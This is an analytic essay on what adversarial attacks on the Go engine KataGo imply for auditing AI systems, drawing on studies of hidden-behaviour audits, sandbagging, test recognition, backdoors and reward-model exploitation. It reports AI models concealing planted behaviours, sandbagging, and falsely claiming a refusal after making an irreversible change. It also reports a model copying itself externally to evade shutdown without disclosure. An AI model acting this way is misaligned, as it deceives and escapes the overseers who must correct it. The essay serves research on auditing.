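The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed a behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents that described it, and others from example conversations. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest. Before any concealment training, models that had learned from documents admitted their behaviour in about 51% of test answers, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The stronger concealment training reduced this to about 2%.

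### When the developer tries to fool the auditor

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise, in which one team tried to fool another. The first team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning that they hid their abilities during a test, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits intended to mislead the auditors. The second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

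The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly labeled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, in which they were allowed to train the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have gotten 2.5 right on average.

Permission to train the models was still useful, because training on one correct solution to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the same training also improved some harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training was therefore more reliable for developers removing sandbagging than for auditors trying to detect it.

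Auditors did much better when the models did not try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on five models. A person working with an automated auditor identified the three that researchers had trained to sabotage the company and accused neither of the two harmless ones. Five models in each exercise are too few to give a precise success rate, but the difference between the results suggests that concealment is a serious obstacle.

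*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) describes a newer method that also uses training to expose faults. It reports success on all seven AuditBench models in its final test. The researchers had started with 13 and removed six that did not show their planted behaviour clearly enough. To stay in the test, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. The result is promising for auditors who are allowed to train the model, but it doesn't show how well the method finds faults that appear only rarely, as KataGo's did.

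We can learn little from these exercises about auditors who are weaker than the system they examine. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor in their main tests, and it is generally more capable than the Llama model it investigated. Taylor and colleagues' auditors were specialists examining the same Llama model, and they still failed. To learn how much an auditor's ability matters, researchers would have to have auditors of different strengths examine the same models with the same tools.

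### Agreement and conflict with the Go results

The language-model results agree most closely with the Go results on defences, since in both fields systems that resisted known attacks often failed against an attacker who adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues note that image-recognition systems became meaningfully more robust only when their developers generated new attacks throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack used in that training. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go were a slower version of this approach, and the final engine still lost most of its games to the latest adversary at 4,096 visits.

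The Go and language-model results conflict most clearly on how much the gap in ability matters. On Panfilov and colleagues' curve, an attacker far weaker than its target almost never succeeds, yet a program with a beginner's rank beat KataGo in nearly every game. The difference may come from practice. The language-model attackers had 25 attempts at each request and did not train against the target, while the Go adversary updated its network over about a million games. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model trained to attack might not follow their curve. They add that existing attackers of this kind often do poorly against newer targets. The Go adversary also did poorly against engines it had not trained on.

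General ability may also protect language models more directly than it protected KataGo. A more capable language model tends to be better at following safety rules and working out what a user intends, which helps it refuse harmful requests. KataGo became much stronger at ordinary Go without learning to judge large rings, because it rarely encountered them.

Language-model auditors also have more trouble telling when they have succeeded. The auditors in the sandbagging exercise accused three harmless models because they had no test as clear as a lost game of Go or a contradiction between two chess ratings.

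Finally, a language model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily automated audits of programming tasks could be told apart from real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the audits' realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often the models cheated on their tasks.

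## Does Go show that weaker parties can audit stronger systems?

The case for weak-to-strong auditing generalises from what happened to KataGo. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Very strong systems can still have serious failures.
2. A weaker party can find some of these failures with modest means.
3. The weaker party can recognise a failure once it has found one.
4. So a system's strength does not, by itself, put it beyond audit.

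The conclusion leaves open how often a weak auditor would succeed. Wang and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they recommend trained attacks for finding faults that ordinary use misses, but their advice applies equally to an auditor as strong as the system it attacks. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, defended a version of premise 1 two years before the attacks on KataGo. Casper hypothesized that even a superintelligent system may have stable delusions that lead it to make obviously irrational decisions when an opponent sets up the right situation. Casper drew the candidate delusions from paradoxes in decision theory, the study of rational choice, rather than from tests of existing systems.

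Go establishes premise 1 for at least one system, which was not certain beforehand. One of the researchers later recalled that about half of the people who offered an opinion on the project thought it was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, while the other half thought weaknesses obviously existed and weren't worth demonstrating.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on what counts as modest. The attackers were much weaker than KataGo at Go, but they were a professional research team with an expert player, access to KataGo's published code and networks, and enough compute to use 14% as much as KataGo's training did. Premise 3 is easy to satisfy in Go because anyone can count the final score. Whether these two premises hold for other systems depends on how many of these conditions also apply there.

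### What made the audit possible

KataGo's weights stayed fixed while the adversary trained, so a mistake that worked once would usually work again. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *human beats sota go ai by learning an adversarial policy* contrasts this with human experts, who remember losing to a trick or hear about it from others. A developer can easily freeze a copy of almost any AI model for an audit, but the findings apply only to that copy, so the auditor has to check again after each update.

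The adversary also played about a million training games, which took only computing time. Another commenter in the same discussion calls this kind of access "heavily load bearing", since nobody can practise on a person this way. A third imagines a program that plays the same professional millions of times, travelling back in time after each game, while a Go expert studies the games. The expert might well find a blind spot that the professional had never noticed. If so, the Go result partly reflects what unlimited retries can do, and human skill might look just as fragile under the same treatment.

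Auditors can also retry tests on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), but more slowly than in Go. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested nine models on tasks in simulated business software and rebuilt the database before each run. The study had 2,128 runs in total, while the Go adversary trained on about 475 times as many games. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits of the AI model Beam in which another model simulates every tool and service. The auditor can roll the conversation back and try a different continuation, as a Go player can return to an earlier position. If a simulation is not realistic enough, the auditor has to run each trial in the real world, where triggering a failure would cause the harm the audit was meant to prevent.

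The adversary could predict KataGo's replies because it could query KataGo's network. A developer can give auditors the same access to any model, but outsiders testing a commercial product often see only its answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker without access could train a second network to imitate the victim from its games. They expected this to take more than the tens of millions of time steps that other researchers had needed to imitate simulated robots. Access seems to matter less once someone has found the weakness, since people have used the ring attack to beat FineArt, a closed commercial engine.

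The small number of possible moves in Go probably mattered less than it seems. On an empty board the adversary has 362 options, including a pass, and its network can assign a probability to each. Tseng and colleagues count this as an advantage for the defender, because the attacker has few ways to interfere. Having few options also makes the attacker's search simpler, but there are still about $10^{25}$ ways to play the first ten moves, far too many to try. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word messages to a language model. In both cases an attacker needs some sign of progress to guide the search, and with one can succeed after trying only a tiny fraction of the options.

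### Judging failures without a final score

An AI agent's closest equivalent to a final score in Go is a record of what it changed. Khurdi measured this without a language model, by comparing the database before and after each run. In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for a review board's approval before making an irreversible change. Models from one family sometimes made the change but said they had refused, so an auditor who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

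Many failures leave no such record, so the auditor has to judge the model's answers, and the result can depend on which auditor is used. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) used language models of several sizes to probe other models and score their safety. Stronger auditors gave the safe models lower scores, and the strongest gave them scores so close together that the test could no longer tell the models apart. In Go, a stronger auditor might win more games, but it would not change who had won a finished game.

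To win outright in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging exercise, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each model hiding its abilities was doing so, and at most 50% confident that each harmless model was. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. This is a sensible standard for an exercise, where someone knows the right answers, but in a real audit nobody does, and clear evidence can still support a wrong accusation.

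### When the system can recognise a test

KataGo plays every game to win, and the adversary's moves don't reveal that the game is a test. Language models, however, can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. Its measure of success was the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each family of closed models scored highest.

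These scores depend partly on how researchers run the test. Questions that brought out one model's ability could leave another scoring near chance, so Li and colleagues chose questions for each model separately. They also found that 11% of the variation in the ratings of real-use transcripts was due to which model wrote them, and they partly corrected for this.

A model's unprompted remarks are a poor guide to what it has recognised. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested without being asked 11.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An auditor who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less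 aware of being tested.

Whether a model recognises a test matters to an auditor if that changes what the model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues, in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being evaluated changed how often it acted covertly. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

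In one of the Beam audits, the model learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish a job. It began copying itself to an external workspace so that a copy could finish the work, and never disclosed this. Beam's developers caution that the model may recognise such scenarios as artificial, so the result does not establish what it would do in real use. The Go researchers did not have this problem, because the attack their program learned in private also worked on a public server.

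### Finding, certifying and repairing

People use "audit" for three different tasks. The first is finding a failure, which takes one good example. The second is certifying that no serious failure remains, which is a claim about every opponent or input the system could meet. The third is repairing the system so that the failure, and preferably others like it, no longer occurs.

The Go researchers repeatedly found failures, even in engines trained to resist earlier attacks. Repairs worked against known attacks but not new ones. The researchers did not certify any engine, because failed attacks cannot show that no weakness remains.

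The argument at the start of this section is therefore about finding failures, while someone deciding whether to release a system would usually like assurance that none remain. How much harder that is to provide depends on how many faults the system has. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could remove, or so many that someone can always find another. Suppose an auditor has a 90% chance of finding each fault, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is 81% if there are two faults, 35% if there are ten, and practically zero if there are a hundred. The auditor doesn't know which case applies, because that depends on how many faults are still undiscovered.

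### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that a fault shows up in a fraction $f$ of ordinary games. If the games are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all miss it is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If a fault appears in 1 of 1,000 games, a test of 1,000 random games has a $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, chance of missing it. An auditor who initially saw a 50% chance that such a fault existed should still see about a 27% chance after 1,000 clean games. Reducing the chance of missing the fault to below 5% requires 2,995 games. If the fault appears in one game in a million, a test of 1,000 games would miss it 99.9% of the time, and the auditor would need about three million games to reach the same 5% threshold.

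These figures hold only if the auditor notices the fault whenever it appears. Large, vulnerable rings probably appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 natural Go games, and even then the mistake affects the game only if the opponent attacks the ring. An auditor who sampled random games against ordinary opponents would therefore miss KataGo's weakness more often than the formula suggests.

Failures that are more common can also escape a short audit. Khurdi counted 13 combinations of model and task in the main development tests that sometimes led to damage. On average, a single run of one of these combinations caused no damage 80% of the time. The most capable model in the study caused damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run of the task would miss the problem 84% of the time, and 18 runs would catch it with 95% probability. Repeating runs is a practical way to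 find a fault that appears in one run in six, if the auditor has chosen the right task, but it is much less practical for a fault that ordinary use hardly ever triggers.

### When a deliberate search finds nothing

A deliberate search can find such rare faults because it steers towards them. If it fails, the auditor needs to know how likely it was to succeed. Let $p$ be the auditor's initial probability that the system has a serious fault, and $d$ the chance that the search would find the fault if there is one. After a failed search, the probability falls to

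$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If a fault is initially 50% likely, a failed search that had a 90% chance of finding any fault that existed lowers that probability to 9%, while one that had a 20% chance lowers it only to 44%. Auditors rarely know this chance, $d$, and the progress of a search can mislead them about it.

The KataGo researchers came close to demonstrating this by accident. After they patched the engine against the pass attack, their next adversary made so little progress that they doubted their method could beat the patched engine. They considered cancelling the run but let it continue because some of their GPUs were idle. A few days later, the adversary found a strategy that worked, and its win rate jumped. This adversary went on to develop the ring attack.

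If the researchers had cancelled, their search would have failed even though they were a capable team and the engine was badly flawed. They might reasonably have reported that a simple patch had made KataGo much harder to exploit. The adversary also needed roughly 300 million training steps to go from beating KataGo without search to reliably beating it at 4,096 visits. If the researchers had stopped in between, they might have concluded that search was an adequate defence.

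A failed search rules out faults that the same method would have found easily. To learn more, an auditor can run the method on systems with known faults and measure how often it finds them. This gives an estimate of $d$, but the estimate may be too high if the unknown faults are harder to find than the known ones.

An auditor can also overlook evidence that a search turns up. Sheshadri and colleagues checked for this by giving a language model only the output of an auditing tool and asking for ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. If the guesses include the right answer but the full audit missed it, the auditor failed to use evidence the tool had produced, and another tool would not fix that.

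### Errors of skill and hidden aims

KataGo loses its ring-shaped groups because it misjudges them. It plays to win and has no incentive to hide the weakness, so it will make the same mistake no matter who is watching. A system with a hidden aim might behave well whenever it suspected a test and misbehave only when nobody could stop it. It would use its abilities against the auditor, so a stronger system would be harder to audit. On this view, the Go result is evidence about incompetence, while auditors of advanced AI are at least as worried about deception.

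The best reply is that deception is also a skill. To hide an aim, a system has to recognise tests, keep its story consistent and guess what the auditor can see. If it learned these skills through training, they may work well in familiar situations and badly in rare ones, just as KataGo judges familiar groups of stones well and some rare ones badly. An auditor could search for situations where concealment fails without being better at deception than the system.

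Access to a model's internal activity may help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found that a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. An auditor could use such a classifier to check whether a model was treating a conversation as a test, even if its output never mentioned one. Li and colleagues also cite several experiments in which altering this kind of activity changed how models behaved on safety tests, so an auditor could compare a model's behaviour with and without the alteration.

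A weaker party could plausibly audit a deceptive stronger system, but Go provides no evidence that this works. The Go adversary received a clear reward whenever it won. An auditor looking for a moment when the system fails to hide its deception may get no signal until the search has succeeded, and may not recognise the lapse even then. Some hidden faults also don't depend on the system's skill. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a kind of planted fault that no examiner with realistic computing power could detect, even with a complete description of the model.

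### What an auditor can find, an attacker can find

Anyone can download KataGo and practise against it in private, which made it easy to attack as well as to audit. Publishing an audit's findings can also help attackers, just as the adversary's game records helped people beat other engines.

Auditors can have some advantages over attackers if the developer cooperates. They can test a system before its release, query it in ways that the public can't, and report a failure privately. KataGo was already public, so an attacker could have started as early as the researchers did, but the developer of a closed model can give its auditors a head start.

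That head start helps only with faults that the auditors find and the developer can repair. In the example with ten faults and a 90% chance of finding each, the auditors would miss at least one about 65% of the time. An attacker who used the auditors' methods would tend to miss the same faults, but one with a different approach might find them.

One commenter in *human beats sota go ai by learning an adversarial policy* expects the first superintelligent systems to still have several weaknesses, which people could use as a last line of defence if they were losing control. Casper also considers how someone might implant such weaknesses deliberately. Anyone relying on one would have to leave it unrepaired and keep it secret from hostile people and from the system itself.

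## Does Go show that superhuman skill can rest on unreliable concepts?

Go players spend much of their early training learning to recognise liberties, living groups and dead groups. In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a Go player recalls that getting better at the game was largely a matter of getting better at this. Because Go has few other basic concepts, the player was certain that AlphaGo and its successors had learned these reliably. KataGo had learned only approximations, which worked in almost every training game but failed on large rings of stones, and a much weaker player could exploit that failure to win.

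The failure is surprising because the rules define liberties exactly, every game involves them, and ordinary code even supplies KataGo's network with some of the counts. If tens of millions of games did not produce a reliable concept under these conditions, good results in ordinary use are weak evidence that an AI system has reliable concepts of vaguer things, such as honesty or harm. This step from Go to other subjects is open to dispute, because a system that learns about the world from many sources may have more chances to correct a faulty concept than an engine that only sees Go boards.

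### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

The post treats the result as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed. According to the hypothesis, different learners who study the same world tend to settle on the same concepts, because those concepts are the most useful summaries of it. For example, a child, a botanist and a neural network should all end up with roughly the same concept of a tree. If the hypothesis is true, it should be easier to tell an AI system what people want, because the system will already have the concepts people use.

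One commenter on the post defended the hypothesis by saying that natural abstractions are real but hard to find. Another replied that a concept is hardly natural if a corrupted version of it is just as easy to find. This commenter took the hypothesis to mean that any learner must converge on natural concepts. Something slightly different from the concept of a tree can exist, but no learner should settle on it. KataGo seems to have settled on a slightly wrong concept of liberties, which matches the real one almost everywhere in normal play. The first commenter conceded that this weakens the hypothesis, but thought KataGo had almost learned the natural concept and that training it to resist attacks would bring it closer.

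David Wu answered that ordinary games contain almost no data to distinguish the correct way of counting liberties from the faulty one. A small difference in how easy the two methods are to learn can then decide which one a network learns. If Wu is right, which concept is natural depends partly on the learner and its data, and the hypothesis has to specify both before anyone can test it.

Another reader had the opposite intuition from the post's author, and saw the adversary's play as a further round of natural abstraction, applied this time to the errors in KataGo's concepts. The author was unsure what this meant, and asked whether the reader meant that the weakness can be described in terms of living groups and races to capture. The author noted that the adversary might instead have won through a series of reasonable-looking moves that KataGo answered badly, without anyone being able to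 identify a strategy.

Several engines that different teams trained separately misjudge the same ring positions, and so does the transformer engine. The engines did converge, as the hypothesis predicts, but on a concept that differs from the human one, which is the wrong kind of convergence for alignment. However, most of them learned by AlphaZero-style self-play, so their agreement may come from that shared method.

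### One bug or many?

A concept can be mostly correct and still fail in one rare case. A child might count people in a line correctly but, when they stand in a circle, forget where the count began and keep going round. Most adults would say the child can count but has missed one point, because a single hint would fix the mistake for circles of every size.

KataGo's later history suggests that its problem was more than one bug in an otherwise sound concept. After training on some kinds of ring, it still lost to others, and in the nine rounds of attack and defence it had to learn each new version separately. A single bug should have needed fewer corrections.

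The later attacks don't show that KataGo's concepts are unreliable everywhere, since nearly all of these attacks use rings. The main exception is the gift attack, in which the network overlooks a rule about repeating positions. If KataGo had hundreds of unrelated errors that were equally easy to exploit, adversaries with different starting points would probably have found a wider variety. But each training run stops exploring once it has a way to win, so KataGo may have other errors that these runs didn't find.

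Earlier evidence also showed that Go engines had trouble with unusual positions. A blog post from the trading firm Jane Street describes problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a classical collection of Go problems. Its shapes are so strange, and its fights need such precision, that earlier engines almost completely failed to analyze it correctly. The post also lists large-scale fights and blind spots for particular unusual shapes as known weaknesses of "otherwise superhuman bots". This suggests that the ring is an especially exploitable case of a broader difficulty with shapes that seldom occur in training.

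### Tests of concepts in other systems

Nobody knows the correct evaluation of most Go positions, so researchers can't simply check an engine's concepts against the truth, as they can in games that mathematicians have solved. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested AlphaZero-style programs on two solved games, Connect Four and Chomp. Perfect play in Chomp follows from each position's Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that doesn't belong to any position one move away. If those positions have the numbers 0, 1 and 3, for example, the current one has the number 2. A position with the number 0 is lost for the player to move.

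The ordinary program played both games strongly, but Kong and colleagues stress that strong play need not be perfect. A program can win most of its games without having learned the exact rule. They compared the ordinary program with a version that also trained on correct moves from a solver, which supply some of what self-play may fail to teach. Wu similarly added code to KataGo that works out ladders.

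A concept can also be unreliable because other concepts interfere with it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied this in small artificial networks and image classifiers. A network often has to represent more features than it has separate dimensions to store them in, so the features overlap. If feature $i$ is active at strength $a_i$ and overlaps with a target feature by $\epsilon_i$, the false signal for the target is

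$$\sum_i a_i\epsilon_i$$

Suppose the signal for "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 40 unrelated features, and the network ignores any cat signal below 0.5. In an ordinary picture, two of the 40 features are fully active and produce a false signal of 0.1, which has no effect. An attacker who makes all 40 features half active produces a false signal of $40\times0.5\times0.05=1$, and the network detects a cat.

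Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how often the features occurred. Networks whose features overlapped more were generally easier to fool, and training them on attacks reduced the overlap. They could not control the overlap directly in a real image classifier, so the evidence there is indirect. Overlap would also explain why robust networks tend to do worse on ordinary inputs, since reducing it leaves room for fewer features.

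KataGo's error looks more like a faulty rule than interference between sound concepts. An attacker can't add faint noise to a Go board, and closing a ring with one stone is enough to cause the error. But Gorton and Lewis did not test Go engines, so interference could still contribute.

### What "superhuman" describes

In Scientific American's 2024 article *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who heads FAR AI, said the team had started to say "typically superhuman". Wu told the magazine that strong engines are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. The post originally went further and called Go "unsolved". Commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out its result under perfect play, a far higher standard than beating every human, and the author agreed to rename the post.

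Whether an engine is superhuman on average also depends on what its opponents currently know. Suppose 1,000 strong players face an engine. 999 lose every game, and one, who knows the ring attack, wins 90%. The engine wins 99.91% of all games but only 10% against its worst opponent. If the other 999 players learn the attack equally well, the average also falls to 10%, although the engine has not changed.

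People's worst-case performance is harder to assess. The post's author expects that a program trained against Magnus Carlsen would find flaws in his play, but that only an elite grandmaster could exploit them. Nobody can test this, because Carlsen can't play a million games without changing how he plays. FAR AI's research agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), suggests that people may have similar blind spots that are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive. It cites cult members who gave up their possessions, freedom or even lives under other people's influence.

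Huan Zhang, a computer scientist interviewed by Scientific American, thought the main lesson of the result was how poorly people understand the systems they build. Zhang warned against reading it primarily as a sign that people will keep important cognitive advantages over AI.

### When one AI system judges another

Gleave and colleagues also draw a consequence for AI systems that train or check other AI systems. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that substitutes imperfectly for human feedback by predicting how people would rate an answer. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), developers use these networks to select training data, supply the reward in reinforcement learning and moderate a deployed model's answers.

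FAR AI's agenda calls the system being trained the "main system" and the system that judges it the "helper". Training rewards the main system for whatever the helper rates highly, so it pushes the main system towards behaviour that the helper overrates, whether or not the main system is trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose a developer trained a new Go engine on KataGo's estimated chance of winning instead of on the results of games. During a ring attack, KataGo estimates that the side with the doomed ring has a more than 99% chance of winning. The new engine would therefore receive almost full reward for leaving its ring undefended, and would learn to repeat KataGo's mistake.

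The conditions that made the attack on KataGo possible are often present in this kind of training. Between updates the helper is a fixed network, the main system can make a huge number of attempts, and each attempt receives a score. Developers usually limit the resulting exploitation with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour. If the starting model gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$, the trained model gives it $\pi(y)$, and the reward model scores it $r(y)$, training tries to maximise the average of

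$$r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy by this measure gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

Suppose sensible answers score 5, while a piece of gibberish with a starting probability of one in a million wrongly scores 10. The trained model produces the gibberish about 0.015% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 99.8% of the time with $\beta=0.25$. A strong penalty prevents the exploit but also stops the model from improving much on its starting behaviour.

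The risk depends on what the helper does. FAR AI's agenda gives these subjective ratings for several ways of using one:

| Use of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Helping people judge difficult work, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
| Providing behaviour to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
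| Answering questions as many cooperating copies, which a new model then imitates | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Auditing is relatively robust because the audit's verdict does not directly train the main system. That advantage shrinks if a developer responds to a failed audit by adjusting the training and trying again, because each attempt is another chance to produce a system that passes because of an error in the audit. The agenda compares this to a Go player on the team who needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt the ring attack to Leela Zero.

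### Would more human feedback be enough?

When Gleave and colleagues' post appeared on the Alignment Forum, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that exploitable helper models were a serious problem. He agreed that a lack of robustness matters in general, but argued that training on human feedback already handles it well. When a model learns to exploit its reward model, people can rate the new answers and correct the reward model's error. The reward model only has to be right about the kind of answers the current model produces. An exploitable reward model would mainly increase the amount of human feedback that training needs. Greenblatt thought companies already had strong commercial reasons to reduce that amount, and that briefly rewarding a model for an exploit would do little lasting harm to its behaviour.

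Gleave accepted much of this for the ordinary case. If people keep correcting the reward model, the worst outcome is probably a model that moves from one exploit to the next, which would be useless but not very dangerous. However, Gleave thought the need for extra feedback could be a much larger problem than Greenblatt suggested, because the amount required might grow exponentially with task difficulty.

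The deeper disagreement was about tasks that people can't judge. Suppose a company wants a model to do much better than people at some task. The starting model has learned mostly from human work, so it needs a lot more training, and enough new human ratings would be too expensive. The company therefore relies on a reward model, which the model being trained then exploits. Other AI systems could help people judge the work, but these helpers may be exploitable too, and people who can't judge the work can't correct them. Gleave suggested that a helper might learn to answer "I don't know" in suspicious cases, which may be easier than learning to judge every case correctly.

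People can be fooled even on simpler tasks. FAR AI's agenda mentions a training process that learned to make an object look grasped when it was not. More ratings from the same viewpoint would have reinforced that behavior.

Gleave also proposed a way to avoid rewarding exploits at all. After each stage of training, people would rate the model's answers and correct the reward model. The developer would then return the main model to its earlier state and repeat the stage with the corrected reward. This would take more feedback, and the increase would measure how much extra work robustness requires. Greenblatt asked what safety benefit this would bring beyond using feedback efficiently, and saw no important one.

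The Go result supports Gleave's premise that training can find errors in a very capable network, but it can't settle the dispute. Anyone can count the score of a finished game, so people could always correct the network. Whether exploitable helpers are dangerous depends on how often AI systems will do work that people cannot check, even with help.

### Is it only a curiosity?

Some researchers who study multiplayer games thought the result was unsurprising, because simple self-play does not guarantee a policy that is hard to exploit. The KataGo attackers replied that most of the machine-learning experts they consulted beforehand had expected the attack to fail.

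A commenter on the post by Gleave and colleagues was impressed by the work but not surprised, since neural networks have no useful worst-case guarantees. The commenter thought the new information was that such weaknesses were not too hard to find. The commenter predicted that many people would either call the result obvious or expect a fix for circular groups to leave no further weaknesses, but hoped they would instead stop relying on neural networks to be free of weaknesses where safety is critical.

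Another participant called the attack "a curiosity at best". They thought that it exploited a weakness of one type of neural network and that new training would almost certainly remove it.

The first commenter agreed that Go itself might not matter and that people might never find another weakness if they had no reason to look, but asked whether the sceptic would bet at odds of 1,000 to 1 that 50 researcher-years of searching would find nothing new. The commenter argued that Go was only an example of a wider problem, and that in 2015 many people would have predicted that such attacks could not work against vastly superhuman Go engines. The commenter asked for predictions about which future systems would be free of these weaknesses, preferably predictions that researchers could test before anyone builds a superintelligent system. The sceptic replied that their own comment had been only about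 this one weakness.

The evidence so far is against even that narrower claim. The transformer engine had the same weakness, so it isn't limited to one type of network, and KataGo still lost to new ring attacks after more than a year of extra training. But no published attack has targeted a network later than the one from May 2024, and the stronger networks released since then may do better.

After the experiments, Gleave expected robustness to improve less with scale than he had previously expected. In 2024 he told Scientific American that if researchers can't fix the problem in a simple domain like Go, they are unlikely to fix similar problems such as jailbreaks in the near term. That inference is weaker than it looks, because language models have protections that KataGo lacks, including the ability to recognise a harmful request.

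In its 2023 agenda, FAR AI gave a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, 45% that it would be solved afterwards and 35% that it never would be. It counted robustness as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller exploits remained. FAR AI drew some hope from cryptography, where codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades before designers produced ciphers that have withstood sustained attack.

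The agenda also proposed a measurement that could test such forecasts sooner. Researchers would track how quickly ordinary ability and resistance to attack each improve as systems grow. If resistance improves more slowly, the gap between average-case and worst-case performance will widen, and if it improves faster, the gap should eventually close.
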